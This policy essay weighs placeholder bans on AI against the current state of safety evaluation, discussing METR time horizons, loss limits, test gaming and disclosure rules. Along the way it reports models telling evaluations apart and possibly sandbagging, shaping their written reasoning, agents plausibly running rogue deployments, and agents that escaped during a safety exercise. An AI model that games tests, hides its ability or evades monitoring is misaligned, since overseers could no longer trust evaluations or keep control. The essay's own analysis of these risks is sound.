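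METR's notes summarize a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor. They had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. In its summary, METR doesn't say that the models then changed their behavior. But a model that can make this distinction could behave well in alignment evaluations while still showing its full ability in capability evaluations.

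A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of ability. METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that tampering already made it hard to test how models tend to behave, and that capable models may hold back on other tests too. METR had improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. It was also exploring probes that examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is reasoning about being tested.

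Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can check it for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. METR studied how well models could control this text when told what to put in it. A small amount of extra training raised four models' average success rate from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training. That rate is still low, so the text remains useful evidence, but a regulator couldn't assume it will stay useful in later models.

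### Ruling danger out is harder than finding it

Testers know a model can do a dangerous task once it has done it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have used a poor scaffold, stopped too early or chosen the wrong task, or the model may have held back. A success can be hard to interpret too, as with the biology tests that left Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity".

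A trial with real people can narrow the range of possible answers, but only at great expense. If 50 novices used a model and none completed a simulated attack, the upper bound on their success rate would be about 6%, so as many as about 600 successes among 10,000 similar people would still be consistent with the trial. A tighter bound would require many more novices.

An official who can block a dangerous model needs only one convincing demonstration of danger, which current tests can sometimes provide. A placeholder ban usually keeps a model off the market until testers have ruled the danger out. To do that, they must eliminate every explanation for a clean result other than the model being safe, which is the kind of proof they find hardest to produce.

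### What testers could measure in late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve showing how an AI agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent should have a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a human expert two hours. The two hours refers to the human's working time, not the agent's.

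METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, which amounts to nearly 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart showed. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used. If a law had set the limit at 24 hours, METR could not have determined whether the model was above or below it.

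*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 16 hours could become 7 or 37. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The measure is therefore much better for tracking progress than for deciding whether a model is above a legal limit.

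Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a regulator set safety levels at equal multiples of task length, the steps in ability between them would be unequal.

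METR's next update came on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

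Tasks like these may be closer to real research than automatically scored coding problems. But they rely on the judgment of METR's staff, so another group of testers might score them differently. The results also suggest that regulators can't yet count on AI to design the better tests they need.

### A measure that doesn't depend on tasks

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit in November, based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Companies would promise not to go below a set loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone". That would be a voluntary placeholder ban if they adopted the limit before defining the milestone.

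Loss has an advantage over time horizons because testers don't have to invent new tasks each time models improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

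OpenAI's models show how much this matters. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan compared the models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
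| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do but doesn't show the most it can do, which is what a safety limit needs.

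Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's numbers with OpenAI's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Testers have already tried to estimate the third. Anthropic's current safety policy has a threshold for AI that appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it thought AI's own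 work probably caused most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. But the threshold is near the middle of METR's range, and some of the increase may have had other causes. The policy doesn't specify how certain anyone has to be, so a skeptic could disagree using the same estimate.

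### Whether a gate would improve the tests

None of the AI laws and bills described so far sets a score that a frontier model must reach before release, so there is no direct evidence yet of how such a requirement affects research. The closest evidence comes from voluntary arrangements.

A binding rule might lead companies to pay for better studies. Anthropic supported its wet-lab trial because its own policy required it to deal with ambiguous results, but one company's trial is thin evidence. METR says companies also give it free use of their models for its work, and a tester that depends on this might hesitate to criticize them.

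METR has criticized Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI even though they gave it access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

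Testers got this access without a legal ban in place. A law would matter most if a company refused access, and it could also let testers decide which records they need.

Requiring an evaluation before release would also require many more testers. A METR time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every important model. After its May 2026 update, METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If those models had needed an estimate before release, their developers would have had to wait, much as e-cigarette companies waited for the FDA.

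### Tests that are easy to pass

A company may look for the cheapest way to satisfy the test, even if that does nothing for safety. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example for pretraining loss, in which a company builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any Z in the test data, so its measured loss would be infinite. It would look terrible at predicting text and would easily pass a test that required a minimum loss.

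An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could use subtler ones. It could train the model on data that worsens its loss in a way that is hard to undo, or train it to predict several pieces of text at once. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that it might be unclear whether some of these changes count as cheating. They want auditors to examine the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They still support limits on loss because they think people would notice the worst abuses and could improve the standard.

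No AI company appears to have manipulated its loss in this way, since nobody has yet enforced a limit. In the car industry, by contrast, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Companies can also comply honestly but shift their efforts to something the test doesn't measure. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could lead companies to train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Faisal says may be less safe. OpenAI's models show that companies can gain a lot from reinforcement learning, but they had started using it before anyone proposed the limit.

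*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) discusses how to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way. The simplest definition would count all of a company's work as capabilities work, but then companies couldn't use computing power beyond the limit for safety research. A regulator writing a safety test would face the same choice between a crude rule that is hard to evade and a more precise one that companies can argue about.

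### Research that follows the legal metric

Once a law names a test, researchers may spend their time improving that test instead of looking for dangers it misses. No study appears to have measured this effect in AI evaluation. METR has been free to change its tests, and it added open-ended tasks when its older ones became too easy.

If a federal rule had required the older tasks, an agency might have needed one to two years to replace them. At a doubling every four months, the length of task that models could complete would grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. The agency could shorten this delay by letting a technical body update the tasks, but that body would have considerable power over which models companies could sell.

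### Bad results that stay private

A company that needs a passing score has a reason to keep bad results private. There is little direct evidence that AI companies have hidden bad results because of a pass mark. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a company can withhold important evidence even without one. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

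This may be a good reason, since publishing a better training method could make the race more dangerous. But outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions, and METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could read the full version in private, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

Testers also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a company that saw them in advance could train its model on them. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open-source models, uses only computing providers that agree not to retain its data. But a company that failed a secret test would want to see the questions before accepting the result, and a court might agree that it should. Regulators could show the company the questions it failed and then retire them, but they would need a steady supply of new ones.

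METR and Anthropic agreed on a partial solution to redactions. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A law could give every outside tester the same disclosure rights. It could also require companies to register each safety test before running it, so that failed attempts couldn't go unrecorded.

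## Whether to commit before the tests exist

A legislature that wants a safety standard for AI can wait until the tests improve, or it can ban the activity now and set the standard later. People argued over this choice for other technologies long before there was AI to regulate.

### The case for an early ban

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. When a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are obvious, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then companies have invested heavily and customers depend on the product, so both will resist new controls. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules fits this pattern.

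Uncertainty also tends to favor whoever wants to continue. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites research on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure pushes officials toward optimistic estimates. As a result, they argue, the fleet overfishes despite laws meant to prevent it. Under a ban, the fleet would have to show that the stock could survive the catch.

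Parson finds that Collingridge's dilemma has been less serious in practice than it sounds. Governments did eventually require cleaner cars, though millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Regulators usually caught up when scientists already understood how a pollutant did harm and the damage built up slowly. This suggests that an early ban is most valuable when the harm could be sudden, irreversible, or caused in a way nobody has studied.

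According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's own remedy was for societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and fix cheaply, rather than to ban technologies early. For example, he preferred many small power stations to a few enormous ones. A ban may also turn out to be a mistake. An agency might lift one within months, but lifting the proposed data-center moratorium would probably take 60 votes in the Senate. And a ban that stops all use keeps a technology at the stage when it is easiest to control but hardest to understand.

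### Making companies produce the evidence

Supporters can answer that a ban gives companies a reason to do the research themselves. When an agency has to prove harm before it can act, a company is better off not studying its own product. Karkkainen sees California's Proposition 65 as the model for reversing this incentive. Companies helped the state write its exposure standards, and by one account nobody challenged any of those standards in court.

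But Proposition 65 let businesses keep operating. The Endangered Species Act, another of Karkkainen's examples, is closer to a ban because it prohibits harming a protected animal, including by destroying its habitat. Developers who wanted to build on San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, found protected butterflies there. They offered to build on less land, turn most of the rest into a reserve, replant native vegetation and pay for its upkeep. The US Fish and Wildlife Service thought the offer made sense but could not legally accept it until Congress amended the act in 1982.

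For years afterward, few landowners used the new procedure. Conservation plans were expensive, the criteria for approval were vague, and people who quietly broke the law often got away with it. That changed in the 1990s, when the government threatened to enforce the act across fast-growing parts of southern California to protect a small songbird. By September 2001, landowners and officials across the country had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres.

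A ban is likely to produce evidence only if an official has the power to approve a good proposal and companies expect to be punished for going ahead without approval. California's toy law gives no official that power, and enforcement of the e-cigarette ban has been weak. Even when both conditions hold, the pressure can be unfair. Some Californian landowners said the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the two are hard to tell apart.

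### Agreeing on conditions instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous may still agree about what companies should do if it does. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments before joining Anthropic.

His main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The user might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps more than 10%, the developer would have to stop users from extracting the advice and keep terrorists from stealing the weights. A developer that couldn't do both would not be allowed to release the model or even store it.

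A skeptic gives up little by agreeing now to a pause, until safeguards are in place, if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. If she puts the chance of such a model at 1%, a pause that would cost $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million. Someone who expects such a model next year would expect the safeguards soon. Researchers also benefit because they know which ability to test for.

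The agreement can break down when the test results are ambiguous, as Anthropic's biology results were. Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never completely rule out a dangerous ability. Counting an ambiguous result as dangerous may lead to a pause the skeptic thought would never happen, while counting it as safe gives the worried side much less protection than it expected.

In 2024 Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. He suggested that companies should try them first, and that the practices might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years. Those two years have passed, and the law still sets no threshold that frontier models must meet on safety tests.

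### Criteria that nobody can meet

The statement that Hinton and Bengio supported, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, objected to this condition more than to the ban. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed ever building superintelligence, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But he didn't understand how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved the technology safe. Ball's objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he assumed its drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

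Ball is right that a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, depends on someone proving safety. If that proof is impossible, lawmakers have made developers a promise they can't keep. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doesn't think anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe. He thinks developers would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other technologies.

Parson's account of nuclear power partly supports his argument. Engineers couldn't reliably calculate the chance of a meltdown, so they added several independent safety systems and trained operators to use them. AI regulators could similarly require layers of protection instead of a single score. But nuclear engineers also learned from years of running reactors and studying small failures, which they couldn't have done if governments had banned reactors until the safety rules were complete.

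The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied to Ball that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child-labor rules are much easier to put into practice. Ball's argument is stronger, because inspectors can check a worker's age but have no comparable way to check whether an AI model is safe.

In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*, Tegmark says he wants AI companies to meet safety standards set by an "FDA for AI". The FDA itself has found it hard to set such standards for e-cigarettes.

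If nobody can write criteria that a developer could meet, supporters of a ban may reasonably conclude that the ban should stay. That argument is strong for a technology that could kill everyone, but weak for a toy that could at worst give bad advice.

### Criteria written by whoever knows the subject

When a technology is new, most of the people who understand it may work for the companies developing it. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings determined the limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. An early AI standard could have the same weakness if it depends on a few researchers at the leading companies.

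Waiting might not help, because an industry that grows in the meantime can afford to hire more of the experts. Collingridge expected scientists to disagree and saw nothing wrong with their arguing for particular policies, but he worried that the side with more money could hire more of them. Governments could respond by paying independent experts to criticize a draft standard before it takes effect.

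### Promises that fail under pressure

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and the EU postponed its high-risk rules, so critics can fairly ask what an early commitment is worth if people abandon it when it becomes hard to keep.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes the opposite complaint, that people wait too long to write down their limits. It argues that people writing limits in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deception or only pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things or come close, so the essay argues that companies should pause as if they had made that promise.

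This is good evidence that people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them. But people in 2020 also knew less. A model that deceives a tester in an artificial exercise may be dangerous, or it may be following a cue in the exercise. A promise written before anyone had studied the difference might have stopped the wrong work.

A statute is harder to drop than a company policy, and the hazardous waste bans mostly stayed in place. A commitment can do some good even if it is later broken, as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards suggest.

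### Rivals outside the ban

Karnofsky acknowledges that partial enforcement could handicap careful developers and leave reckless ones free to continue. He suggests an escape clause for voluntary commitments, under which a company could stop complying if a competitor that hadn't made the same promise was close to building a more capable model. The clause lets the careful company keep competing, but the promise could lapse when several companies are close together, which is when they have the most reason to neglect safety.

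How much a ban helps when other places don't have one depends on where the harm falls. A chatbot toy sold in Nevada is unlikely to hurt a child in Sacramento, so California gains from its ban even if no other state has one. But a pathogen designed with a foreign model could spread everywhere, including to places with a ban. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) argues that domestic oversight would make the United States more credible when it asks other countries to limit AI. That seems plausible, but it would take time, which a rival could use to catch up.

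Countries could avoid this problem only by enforcing the same ban together. Ball thinks this would require a global organization with dangerous amounts of power. One of his critics replied that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating such a body. Those bans are reassuring only if AI is as easy to inspect as drugs, aircraft and the other things they cover.

### A simple model of the wait

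Suppose the people writing a standard have the same chance *q* of finishing it each year. The ban can first be lifted after one year. With probability 1 − *q*, there is still no standard and the wait starts over. The mean wait *W* is therefore 1 + (1 − *q*)*W*, which simplifies to *W* = 1/*q*. The mean wait is 2 years if *q* is 0.5 and 20 years if *q* is 0.05.

Let *C* be the yearly loss from keeping the activity banned, minus any harm the activity would have done that year. The expected loss from the ban is *C*/*q*, so the ban is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that.

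Suppose, for illustration, that closure costs $1 billion a year and that a perfect safety test would prevent $10 billion of harm once the activity resumes. A weaker test would prevent less harm, so it justifies a shorter wait.

| Share of the harm the test prevents | Harm averted | Longest mean wait that pays | Lowest *q* that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | 10 years | 0.10 |
| 60% | $6 billion | 6 years | 0.17 |
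| 20% | $2 billion | 2 years | 0.50 |

At *q* = 0.05 the ban costs $20 billion, so it isn't worth having even with a perfect test. If false alarms from the 60% test also keep safe products worth $2 billion off the market, the test's net benefit falls to $4 billion and the longest worthwhile wait to four years.

Legislators don't know *q* when they vote. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. The mean wait is then 11 years, halfway between 2 and 20. Using the average *q*, 0.275, would give only 3.6 years, because it understates how much time the slow case adds. If five years pass without a standard, the chance that *q* is 0.05 rises from 50% to about 96%, and legislators should then expect to wait another 19 years.

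The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- *q* depends partly on the ban. A harsh deadline may raise it, while a ban on experiments may lower it. If *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the mean wait grows from two years to five.
- Regulators might have written the same standard without a ban. In that case, the ban should get credit only for the harm it prevented in the meantime.
- The cost of closure may grow as the technology improves. A ban on a medical AI system might cost little this year and many lives in ten years.
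- An average in dollars hides who pays, and it can't properly represent a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

If the activity does more harm than good each year, *C* is negative and the ban is worthwhile however long it lasts. Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence probably believe this, so telling them the wait could last 20 years won't change their minds.

### Other designs on the same terms

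Legislators have several alternatives to banning an activity and simply waiting for a standard. These differ in how much is lost during the wait, how likely they are to produce a standard, and how well they protect people until one exists.

| Design | Yearly cost of waiting | Effect on *q* | Protection before the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain placeholder ban | Full | Could go either way | Full, if enforced |
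| Strict provisional criteria | Lower, if some products can pass | Rises if companies can earn looser limits with evidence | High |
| Mandatory testing | Testing costs and some delay | Rises as officials study new products | Low, because a company can ignore a bad result |
| Disclosure first | Small | Rises if companies disclose useful data | Low, unless customers or courts react |
| Ban with a sunset | Full until the end date | May fall if companies can wait it out | Full until the end date, then none |
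| Ban that permits research | Nearly full | Higher than under a plain ban | Full, except for danger from the research |

Parson argues that governments facing serious risks may have to control too much at first, provided they can tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) makes a similar case for releasing risk-management practices early and improving them later, as companies do with AI products.

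If a regulator starts with a loose limit and tightens it whenever companies do well, the companies have a reason to hide how cheaply they could do better. If it starts with a strict limit and relaxes it in response to evidence, they have a reason to study their products and share good results, though they may still hide bad ones. Some products must also be able to meet the strict limit, which was not the case with the FAA's early exception for supersonic flights with no measurable boom. Parson also warns that giving technical officials this much discretion would weaken democratic accountability.

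MIRI supports the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on mandatory testing but wants it to require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and to plan for developers abroad. MIRI lists a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones", on AI development as one of the bill's benefits. An opponent could cite the same precedent as a reason to vote against the bill.

In the model, mandatory testing has a low *C* and probably raises *q*, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents little harm. If testing costs $50 million a year and takes 20 years to produce a standard, the total is $1 billion, one-twentieth of the ban's cost. But if a single release could cause a catastrophe, the government might have the evidence and still be unable to stop the release.

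**Disclosure first.** *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes early enthusiasm for the US Toxics Release Inventory, which seemed to reduce pollution just by making companies reveal which chemicals they released. California's Proposition 65 combined warnings with the threat of lawsuits, and one of its authors credited it with an 85% cut in airborne carcinogens from 1988 to 1997, compared with 50% nationally. Other causes may have contributed, and Karkkainen thinks the threat of lawsuits did more than the warnings. Disclosing AI test results may likewise do little unless someone can sue over what the results reveal.

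In the simple model, if legislators know *q*, a sunset doesn't change whether the ban's expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, because it reduces both in the same proportion. A sunset can help when they don't know *q*, because it cuts off the longest waits. In the earlier case, *q* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05, and the test prevents $6 billion of harm. An open-ended ban costs $11 billion on average, for a net loss of $5 billion. With a four-year sunset, the ban costs $2.8 billion on average and averts an average of $3.4 billion of harm, for a net gain of $0.6 billion.

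Companies could erase this gain by stalling until the ban ends. If stalling halves the faster *q* to 0.25, the average cost rises to $3.2 billion and the harm averted falls to $2.6 billion.

Biologists paused some early experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s while they assessed the risks, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. Parson counts this as a success but cautions that they may have been lucky. The pause was easier to enforce because the researchers belonged to a small community and depended heavily on public money. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they are competing private companies.

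A research exemption is safest when the danger comes from wide use, as with toys. It is riskier for AI that could cause harm inside a laboratory. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked another company escaped during a safety exercise that many research exemptions would have allowed.

### Where the two sides really disagree

Ball and the people who want to ban superintelligence agree more than they seem to. He thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and calls AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. But he told Wiblin that government in a democracy "is sort of meant to be reactive", with the public responding to events and officials responding to the public. In the Future of Life Institute's polling, 64% of respondents agreed with its statement and 5% supported the status quo. If that agreement is real and lasting, even an early ban could count as officials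 responding to the public.

Ball and Tegmark differ more over whether small accidents would warn governments in time to react. They also disagree about what superintelligence would be like, so they can expect different things to follow from the same incidents.

If the next generation of models is banned, researchers can finish the safety standard only if they can write tests for powerful models by studying weaker ones. Otherwise, the ban would prevent the work needed to end it. Researchers could start to settle this now by predicting how each new model will do on dangerous tasks before its developer trains it, then publishing how often they were right. A long run of accurate predictions would strengthen the case for a ban. Frequent surprises would make it more likely that the ban would never end, but they would also make the next model more frightening to build.

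Some of the disagreement comes from treating AI as one thing. Parson lists AI among technologies whose names cover so many activities that debate becomes polarized and regulators regulate the wrong things. Someone could consistently support a ban on superintelligence, because a mistake might be permanent, and oppose one on talking teddy bears, because a company can withdraw and fix them.
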